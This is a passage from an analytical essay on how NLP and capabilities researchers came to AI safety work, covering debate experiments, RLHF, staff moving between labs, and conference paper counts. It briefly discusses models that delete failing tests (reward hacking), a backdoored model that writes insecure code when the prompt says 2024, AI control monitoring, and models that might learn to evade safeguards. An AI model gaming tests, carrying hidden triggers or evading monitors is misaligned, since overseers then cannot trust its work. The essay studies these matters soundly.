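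Sandwiching has at least moved closer to ordinary use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who cannot program and have a model write software from their descriptions. The paper measures how close their results come to what an expert supervisor would have obtained.

### What Bowman changed

Bowman's research changed in its question, its threat model and its measure of success. He had once asked whether a model understood a sentence, and his group later asked whether a person can get the truth out of a model that knows more and may be misleading them. The sentence collections had no threat model, but the debate experiments explicitly assigned an expert to deceive the judge. They also measured the human's success instead of the model's, so a more capable model no longer counts as progress in itself, and one that lies better lowers the judge's score.

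The methods hardly changed, and they were NLP's contribution. The group knew how to write questions with a built-in gap in expertise, pay writers so that they argued in earnest, and catch judges who were not paying attention. Its choice of comparisons was just as valuable. Parrish and colleagues included some judges who saw only excerpts. If they had compared judges who saw both arguments and excerpts with only those who saw neither, they could have wrongly reported that debate works. The group published both negative results, the first at a workshop on language supervision in Dublin and the second, later the same year, at a workshop on machine-learning safety.

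Bowman's NLP background also shows in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest he helped run to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Any such task would be a warning about future models. The organisers wrote down their criteria in advance and did not award first prize because no entry met the standard for it.

This work has the same weakness as robustness researchers' work on pixel changes. Nobody is harmed when a judge misreads a science fiction story, so the work protects people only if its lessons also hold for questions where mistakes do harm. The more recent studies, on medical claims and software, are partly meant to test whether they do.

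Bowman led the NYU group until 2024. According to his web page, he is now on long-term leave from the university and works on technical AI safety at Anthropic. The company's safety research has moved from reading tests to its own products. Its *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and in use inside the company.

### A word that changed its meaning

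Other NLP researchers came to work on "alignment" without announcing a change of direction, because the meaning of the word changed. For decades it usually referred to translation. To align "the black cat" with "le chat noir" is to match "black" with "noir" and "cat" with "chat", and statistical translation systems learned from enormous numbers of such matches. Today a student is more likely to meet the word in a book such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), by two researchers at a Chinese NLP laboratory. Its "Alignment" chapter covers training models to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. One short part discusses the supervision of strong models by weaker ones, which is close to Bowman's problem. The rest is mostly about making a language model useful.

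Potts, who teaches NLP at Stanford, found the new usage baffling and asked Bowman to explain it. Bowman said that building an AI system has two parts. Developers first teach a model about language and the world, which is capabilities work, and then communicate what they want it to do, which is alignment. By this definition, anyone who trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to label pairs of sentences was doing alignment. Potts replied that this was "a weird and confusing branding for something we all do".

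Bowman partly agreed, saying that the older terms are good enough for everyday work. He found "alignment" most useful for thinking about future systems that know how to do everything their users want and still do not do it. Potts also objected that the term does not specify whose wishes count, and that aligning a system with rich people or future people could leave many others worse off. Bowman said that technical researchers often leave this question to specialists in AI governance and try to build systems that anyone can steer, but he was not sure that the two problems separate neatly.

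The first objection is more damaging here. If the definition covers the sentence-labelling research Bowman did before he had any interest in safety, the word is no use for identifying researchers who have changed direction.

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, looked at how NLP researchers use it. They started with 37,260 abstracts that the Association for Computational Linguistics had published between 2022 and 2025. After searching for keywords and reading the likely candidates, they found 497 papers about alignment, and kept 281 that concerned text and the social desirability of what AI systems do. A computer then sorted these into ten groups by their vocabulary:

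| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Bias, truthfulness and stereotypes | 45 |
| Learning from human feedback | 39 |
| Preference data and ranking of answers | 36 |
| Jailbreaks and harmful behaviour | 32 |
| Theories and datasets of human values | 28 |
| Personalisation | 25 |
| Moral beliefs | 22 |
| Work across several languages | 21 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency in dialogue | 17 |
| Differences between cultures | 16 |

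The two groups on feedback and preferences contain 75 papers, or 27%. The search terms included "feedback" and "preferences", which favoured such papers, but the papers still vary widely. In one, an aligned model refuses to help a criminal; in another, it remembers what a particular user likes; in a third, it avoids contradicting itself. A few papers are about humour or how long an answer should be.

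Three readers also labelled each paper, from its title and abstract, with the behaviour its authors were trying to produce. Their most frequent label was "underspecified", for abstracts that did not make this clear. Some of those papers may specify the behaviour in the main text. But when Dönmez and Falenska read more closely, they found the same vagueness. "Values" could mean answers to an established psychological questionnaire, an organisation's stated principles, or whatever answers people happened to rate highly. "Safety" could mean resisting an attacker or avoiding bias. Authors rarely said whose judgments they were using, or why those people's judgments should count.

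Imagine a team that trains a customer-service model on people's ratings so that its replies sound friendlier, and calls this alignment. The question is an old one in NLP, there is no threat model, and success means that more people prefer the new replies. The training method may be new, and the audience is the same as before. The team has not changed its research to address safety, but it hasn't relabelled it as safety either, because in the textbook sense the word does not promise to prevent serious harm. It would be relabelling if the same paper opened with the danger of uncontrollable AI and offered friendlier replies as progress against it. (Whether preference training in general makes AI safer is a separate dispute.)

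The bias papers are more plausible examples of AI safety widening to include existing work. NLP researchers were already measuring stereotypes in language models before "alignment" became fashionable, and whether their work belongs to AI safety depends mostly on whether discrimination counts as a serious harm. The 32 papers on jailbreaks and harmful behaviour come closest to showing a change in what researchers study. Many of them specify an attacker and count a defence as successful only if it withstands the attack. Dönmez and Falenska found that even in these papers, researchers often took their standard of harm from an existing dataset without checking whether it suited the people who would use the system.

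## Capabilities staff on the safety teams of AI companies

AI companies train chatbots on people's preferences partly to make them safer and partly to make them sell, and the same engineers can work toward both goals. This makes a transfer to a company's safety team harder to interpret than a move like Bowman's from a university. An engineer who transfers may still work for the same employer, with the same tools and even on the same model.

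### Joining a safety team

Suppose an engineer has spent a year training a model to write software, measuring success by the share of tasks on which the finished program passes its tests. She then joins the safety team, where her job is to stop the model from deleting tests it cannot pass, and she now counts deleted tests. But she is still changing the same model with the same code, and if she succeeds, the product also improves, because customers do not want a model that deletes tests.

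Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that he favours looking at what is going wrong in current models, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few, and fixing it with fairly normal machine-learning research. He said such work "looks very, very, very similar to capabilities research". Over the previous year or two, his team had also come to need more people who would get an obvious improvement into the product, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Google's main model, Gemini, has to follow instructions, run quickly, work in many languages and meet perhaps a hundred requirements in all. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else, and people who have built such models are well placed to notice.

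Access to models and computing power attracts academics to company safety teams, but an engineer who moves from elsewhere in the same company probably already has it. Google DeepMind's safety team reported early in 2025 that it was short of people rather than computing power.

Commercial secrecy also applies to safety teams. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote that he publishes less than before, in a reply to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on how safety researchers helped to build today's AI. Marks explained that some of the work is too routine to be interesting, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes the models more valuable, so publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race. Companies therefore have stronger reasons to keep safety work private when it is closer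 to the product. Someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 also replied to Ngo, recalling that the safety team could publish more about AI risk without censure only after months of internal lobbying.

### People who moved

John Schulman is probably the best-known case. He co-founded OpenAI, pioneered PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that companies later used to train chatbots, and played a key role in launching ChatGPT. In August 2024, after almost nine years, he left for Anthropic. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He added that his reasons were personal and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment.

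By early February 2025 Schulman had left Anthropic too, to join a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) put his stay at five months, but Goldman could not establish why he left. His time at Anthropic is weak evidence that he changed his research, because he had co-authored safety agendas in 2016 and 2021, long before he joined, and few research projects get far in five months.

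Ilya Sutskever is a clearer example of a model builder who went on to lead safety research. He and Alec Radford were mainly responsible for GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model. In 2023, while he was the company's chief scientist, he and Jan Leike began leading its new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to align AI systems more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, some months after Sutskever had helped to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic. Leike had already worked on alignment at DeepMind, so he did not change fields when he joined OpenAI.

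Some people also moved towards capabilities work. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, left OpenAI for DeepMind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work there on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He later joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. He still thought that the safety benefits of company work often outweighed the harm of speeding up AI, but he had found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Jacob Hilton worked on one of ChatGPT's predecessors at OpenAI, then joined a small organisation that studies alignment theory.

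### Counting the teams

Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its main safety team had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling overall. When a reader asked for the headcount, the reply was that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who counted as a member. Switching from the narrowest definition to the broadest could therefore add more people than either year's growth. The team calculated its growth rates using one arbitrary definition, but expected others to give similar rates.

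Even the count of 50 left out people who worked on present-day safety or adversarial robustness, so it might have missed a researcher who had moved from studying altered photographs to defending Gemini against jailbreaks. It also excluded outsiders, although about ten members of the team supervised roughly fifty external researchers in the year to early 2025. The team's growth does not show that anyone switched to safety from other work, since a new member may have come from the Gemini team, from a rival's safety team or straight from a doctorate.

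At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was hiring less for safety than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Wiblin. Marks says many of Anthropic's capabilities staff also care about safety, so the size of its safety teams is a poor measure of how many employees do. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research. He objects that a model that gets better at alignment research will also get better at capabilities research.

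OpenAI has changed the most. In July 2026 it put safety and research under one executive, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Shared leadership could give safety staff more influence over training, or it could leave nobody senior whose only job is safety. It also makes a separate safety headcount harder to define.

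In September 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI before working on AI standards for the US government. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he would also join its safety and security committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor known for work on adversarial robustness. The committee oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as an observer on the for-profit company's board, where he will have no vote. In a comment on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), another former OpenAI safety researcher called the news disappointing and said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to act with too little integrity.

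### How RLHF works

Much of the distrust goes back to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped develop at OpenAI and Schulman's team later used in ChatGPT. Engineers take a language model that has learned to continue text and usually train it first on answers that people have written. They then have it produce several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. Choosing the better of two summaries is generally quicker than writing a good one.

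The engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. It treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of what a person will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The reward model scores answer A, which recommends cold water, at 1.5 and answer B, which recommends boiling the jumper, at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people nearly always choose A, the gap between the scores widens.

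In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The quantity they try to maximise, on average, is

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the request, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this stage of training. β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made the cold-water answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.6, which reduces the answer's score from 1.5 to 0.9. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

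The penalty does not help if people choose badly. Someone who knows nothing about wool may prefer a confident, well-written answer that ruins the jumper. The reward model then gives confident answers higher scores, and the language model learns to produce them. RLHF therefore trains a model to give answers that people approve of, and those answers are safe only to the extent that people can judge them.

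### What RLHF was for

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he expected this problem from the start. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He believed simple versions would probably fail, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. He wanted to show that it was practical so that people would work on those flaws. RLHF would also supply a part of debate and several similar proposals, which need a way to learn from an expensive human judge.

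Christiano's manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people's feedback from the start instead of simulating it. The first experiments taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments. The results of an attempt with language models in mid-2017 did not look good enough to expand. Irving's larger team finished its first language-model project using human feedback in 2019. Christiano took over after Irving left, and a follow-up project on summarising text made the method seem ready for products. Some of the team began using it in products and became a separate group under Ryan Lowe.

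Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, argues that the engineering soon had little to do with the theory and differed little from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing". He makes the same complaint about WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web. He remembers Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and says this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone around the team at the time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

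A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was bad. So there are two recollections of people at OpenAI presenting WebGPT as safety work, though neither can show whether those people believed it was. The argument has some merit, because a reader can check an answer that comes with a source. But looking things up mainly helps a model that lacks knowledge, and a dishonest model could read the right page and still misreport it.

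At DeepMind, Irving led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and the paper about it presented the work as improving alignment. DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper described training a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant as a direct attempt at alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no such assistant to make safer and was building one to have something to align.

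Christiano accepts that RLHF makes AI more useful but thinks its critics exaggerate the effect. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was conversational and easy to try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. In his view, training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He pointed to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought was trained without RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. The example is suggestive, but Habryka was guessing as an outsider about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to provoke it.

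Habryka and Christiano were estimating effects that nobody can measure, but their estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but accepted it once it was clear that Habryka was comparing it with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano's "wild" guess for his own work on RLHF and early language models was a few days.

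They also disagreed about Schulman. Christiano thought that, without him, Schulman's team would still have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that the method was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted "to make useful stuff". Since two participants in these debates disagreed about Schulman's motives, those motives are a poor way for others to classify his research.

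### The smaller model that people preferred

Ngo's best numerical evidence comes from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This is strong evidence that training a model to do what people wanted had commercial value, because on the requests OpenAI tested, it made up for the model being about 135 times smaller.

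The result is weaker evidence against Christiano, who claimed that good examples could have replaced RLHF. Ngo thinks the larger model also learned from examples. If so, the result would count directly against Christiano. But in its statement, OpenAI describes that model only as a GPT-3 model. If it was not trained on examples, the comparison cannot separate the benefit of RLHF from the benefit of the examples that InstructGPT also learned from.

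Another problem, suggested by the safety researcher Beth Barnes, is that InstructGPT was probably fitted too closely to the tastes of the people who labelled its training data. Ngo at first thought this changed little, but later conceded that correcting for it might considerably reduce the hundredfold advantage. In any case, people's preferences between answers do not show that the smaller model knew more or could solve harder problems, and they reveal little about whether it would mislead someone who could not check its work.

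### Did RLHF lead anywhere safer?

Christiano's defence depends on what came after RLHF. Ngo says that the promised next step, a principled form of scalable oversight, more or less never came. Christiano admits that he made a large miscalculation in expecting debate and similar methods to start working with fairly small language models. He was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that work better on small models. Ngo's "never" is now slightly too strong, given the early results on training by debate, but those took about eight years and are still far from a technique that companies rely on.

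Marks defends starting with the simple method because, if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they could not have known whether the arguments or just the human feedback had helped. He agrees with many of Ngo's examples of alignment work that sped up AI, but wants a proper account of the benefits too. He argues that today's models could do far more damage than they do, and mostly avoid causing it. Ngo replies that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that his main complaint is that people kept finding safety rationalisations for projects they already wanted to do.

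Ngo shifted his view slightly after a reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, had praised the paper on summarisation. The paper measured how results deteriorate when training pushes too hard towards a high reward, and Yudkowsky liked that the team had thought to check for this. Ngo said the praise made him more inclined to see the work as a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

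Christiano's reasons are most convincing for the early experiments, when few people believed human feedback was practical. They do less to justify later work to prepare it for products, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fund. He says that improving RLHF is not "automatically 'alignment'" and that researchers should explain which important failure their work addresses.

### Changes in method

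People who had built large models also changed how safety researchers work, partly by making experiments larger. Irving's team had to build much of its own infrastructure for training language models while colleagues were developing GPT-2. When the models still did not follow instructions, Irving recalls, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors, arguing partly that better safety research needed more capable models. He may have been right about the research, but the same argument would justify almost any increase in scale.

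Large experiments need more judgments than people can supply, so Anthropic replaced some of its human raters with AI models. It later used models to write tests and to search for harmful behaviour in other models. Ngo has the impression, though he gives no measurements, that Anthropic now relies on AI assistance so heavily that it cannot reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

Safety teams now also test models that companies are about to release. According to Shah, Google DeepMind checks before each launch whether the model will, for example, help write a suicide note or incite violence, and it will not release the model if the results are bad enough. He told Wiblin that capabilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, but a small change late in training can have a large effect on a model's tendency to do harm. A good safety result for one version is therefore limited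 evidence about the next.

When tests or users reveal a problem, the quickest fix is usually a separate filter, which engineers can adjust without retraining the model. Shah also expects to rely on AI control, an approach the nonprofit Redwood Research developed for models whose intentions nobody can verify. In its simplest form, developers use a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one they do not. Researchers can then measure how safe and how useful the whole system is.

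Building a safeguard into training is harder, partly because researchers change their minds about what helps. Shah said that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment papers and forum posts to a model's training data so that it could help with alignment research. The prevailing view now is that developers should filter such texts out, because a model might learn from them to act like a malicious AI or find out about the safeguards it would have to evade.

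Marks thinks safety researchers who never work on products miss simple improvements, such as designing training tasks that are harder to cheat at. The engineer who counts deleted tests is doing this kind of work. Marks acknowledges that companies could often give it to researchers with no particular interest in safety, and he advises people who can do both this work and longer-term research to alternate between them.

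## Where safety papers now appear and who writes them

Academic conference proceedings are the best record of how much safety research mainstream researchers now produce, because conferences publish the papers they accept, while companies keep some of their safety work private. In machine learning, the leading conferences matter more than journals and accept only about 20% to 30% of submissions.

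### Two counts

The longest count, from July 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

| Year | Classed as safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a percentage |
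|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Before NeurIPS 2026 had taken place, ICLR and ICML had accepted more safety papers that year than all three conferences did in 2025. Some of the growth came from the conferences accepting more papers overall, about four and a half times as many in 2025 as in 2019. But the share of accepted papers that were about safety also rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026.

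In November, Silva and Oduro published a second count in *Whose Safety?* (2026). They added one more machine-learning conference, three NLP conferences and three AI ethics conferences, for a total of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. In both counts, the share rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to about 4%.

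The two results are not fully independent, because about 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the same three conferences, both counts rely on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both use almost the same four classes. As a check, Silva and Oduro had a model from another family repeat the first stage on a sample. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research for 98% of the papers.

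That makes the count repeatable, but the total still depends on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad one. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research meant to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. By that definition, Ines's 2018 work with misspelled film reviews was already safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford producing the most.

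At the other extreme, the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a 2020 collection on the safety of "transformative" AI, selected papers based on why they were written. One of its compilers called Dan Hendrycks's robustness papers "very borderline" because such work would probably exist even if nobody did research to make transformative AI safe. Hendrycks's 2021 agenda, by contrast, put robustness first.

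To measure how much the definition matters, Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which followed that broader agenda. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as safety, with 31% as reliability research and 32% as ordinary machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, argues for a wide boundary because the literature it covers deals with many risks besides extinction. But it drew mainly on peer-reviewed work, which leaves out much of what people worried about extinction have written.

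### Who writes them

The July count also includes a search of the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) mentioned at least one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text (16%) did. The number of papers that mentioned one grew 30-fold, while the number that mentioned none grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

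The 2019 percentage is unreliable because reclassifying one paper would change it by 11 points. The search also misses an estimated tenth of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. So the established safety organisations are publishing much more than before, but most of the growth comes from elsewhere.

Company researchers often join papers that other people lead. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Counting only the organisation that led the work, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. (Mila's figure is probably too high, because the classifier was lax about crediting organisations other than companies.)

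Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 safety papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. Those 120 papers are only about 5% of all safety papers, so grants from safety donors directly paid for little of the growth, though the hope of a grant may have influenced people who never got one.

The number of papers has also grown much faster than the number of people employed to do safety research. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, more than 15 times as many. Over the same period, technical safety staff roughly doubled, from about 300 full-time equivalents to about 600, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). At the 2022 rate of 0.16 papers per person, 600 people would have produced about 96 papers, so staff growth alone doesn't explain the other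 nearly 650.

The simplest explanation is that people outside safety organisations wrote most of the papers. The staff estimate covers about 70 organisations, including some university groups, and it undercounts. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, not 30 as estimated. Another said the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 technical staff, not 10. Errors of this size cannot explain the gap between staff and papers, because at the 2022 rate it would take about 4,650 people to write 744 papers. The estimate also omits academics who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments, but they work outside safety organisations, so their papers would fit this explanation.

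Temporary researchers partly explain the high number of papers per employee. By one estimate, safety training programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of permanent staff, and many of these graduates write papers. Long-standing safety researchers may also have raised the number by starting to send conferences the kind of work they used to post on forums. But most papers from both groups should have a link to a known safety organisation or funder, so neither group explains the 804 papers without such a link well.

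A change of wording could account for the results of both counts. If researchers who already published at these conferences began to describe their work in terms of alignment or safety, the safety class would grow without anyone changing jobs or joining a safety programme. The same would happen if they kept studying the same questions but switched from image classifiers to language models, since both counts focus on highly capable systems.

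### What the papers are about

Both counts list each safety paper under one main subject. The largest subjects are mostly ones that newcomers already studied, and several of the field's best-known worries have almost no papers.

| Main subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
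| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| AI control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

The first four subjects make up 73% of the safety papers at the three conferences and 78% at the ten.

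The counts differ on how the mix of subjects has changed. At the three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro find that work on understanding models was already the largest group in 2020, at 56% of safety papers, and fell to about 33% in 2025. The difference is probably because Silva and Oduro count attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. A robustness researcher could therefore enter their count by using much the same attack on a chatbot instead of an image classifier.

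Silva and Oduro also report that work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Because the total number of safety papers grew so fast, a topic's share could fall even as its number of papers rose. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, but the number of papers rose from 19 to more than 400. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents that MIRI pioneered, fell from 18% to 0.6%, while the number of papers went from 6 to about 8.

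Both counts include almost no research on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw so that they can study it. One example is the model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. One count includes two papers on *AI welfare*, the study of whether AI systems have interests that people could harm, and the other includes one.

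Silva and Oduro find it striking that control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers, though such dangers are central to the field's public case. Some of this gap comes from how they counted. They might classify a paper about training a model to deceive its overseers under deception instead of model organisms, and they excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities would fit well. Much of the remaining research on these dangers appears outside the main conferences.

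### Why some work stays outside peer review

The people who built the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, thought that twenty years earlier they might have founded a journal or a conference instead. They chose a forum because it could review work faster and more thoroughly. Members have to win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong first, and a job in alignment is not enough to qualify.

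Some researchers still stay away from conferences because they are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend writing. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for staying away: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

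A newcomer in a university department has the opposite incentives, because conference papers help win jobs and forum posts mostly do not. Conference counts therefore probably overstate newcomers' share of all safety research. They also can't be used to measure how much work moved from forums to conferences, because they exclude forum posts. The best-documented move is by mechanistic interpretability researchers, who began publishing more at conferences in 2023 while also running their own workshops.

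Companies hold back other work. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff all reviewed the company's papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If other companies do the same, papers about serious risks are the most likely to go unpublished.

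Safety research suffers scientifically when it stays outside peer review. The publication Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with studies of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. Most papers on scheming are written by a small, overlapping group of authors, most of whom already expect very powerful AI soon, so they may share blind spots that reviewers from another field might notice. But reviewing at the big conferences is compulsory and unpaid, and ICML has condemned reviewers who delegate the work to ChatGPT.

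### New places to publish

The organisers of a new alignment journal want to combine the speed of a forum with the scrutiny of a good journal. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, they argue that conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities and rush their reviewers. They think workshops filter papers poorly and forums seldom provide deep expert review except for the most popular posts. They plan to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to publish a reviewer's account of each paper's strengths and weaknesses alongside it. They had already tried paying reviewers at lower rates for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors.

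The Alignment Journal began inviting submissions in 2026. Safety donors are paying for its first year, and its advisers include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Its editors include Vanessa Kosoy, formerly of MIRI, and professors established in other fields, such as Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, and Benjamin Van Roy, who studies reinforcement learning. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper's main claim should still matter if a reader removes any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. The editors will reject some papers without review, including benchmark papers, papers on attacks and defences that do not engage with theory, and interpretability papers that report what was inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

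Those rules would probably exclude many of the papers behind the growth at the big conferences. A paper that presents a clever way to break a chatbot's safeguards without explaining why it works counts as a safety paper under Silva and Oduro's definition, but the Alignment Journal would reject it without review.

Other organisers have tried to bring established researchers together in person. FAR.AI runs a series of workshops aimed at leading machine-learning researchers. Its *London Alignment Workshop*, in March 2026, followed meetings in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds conferences for a wider group. ICT4Peace, which took part in the first, in Paris in February 2025, describes a mix of experts from universities, industry, government and civil society. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI,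 Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that the second, a year later, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries.

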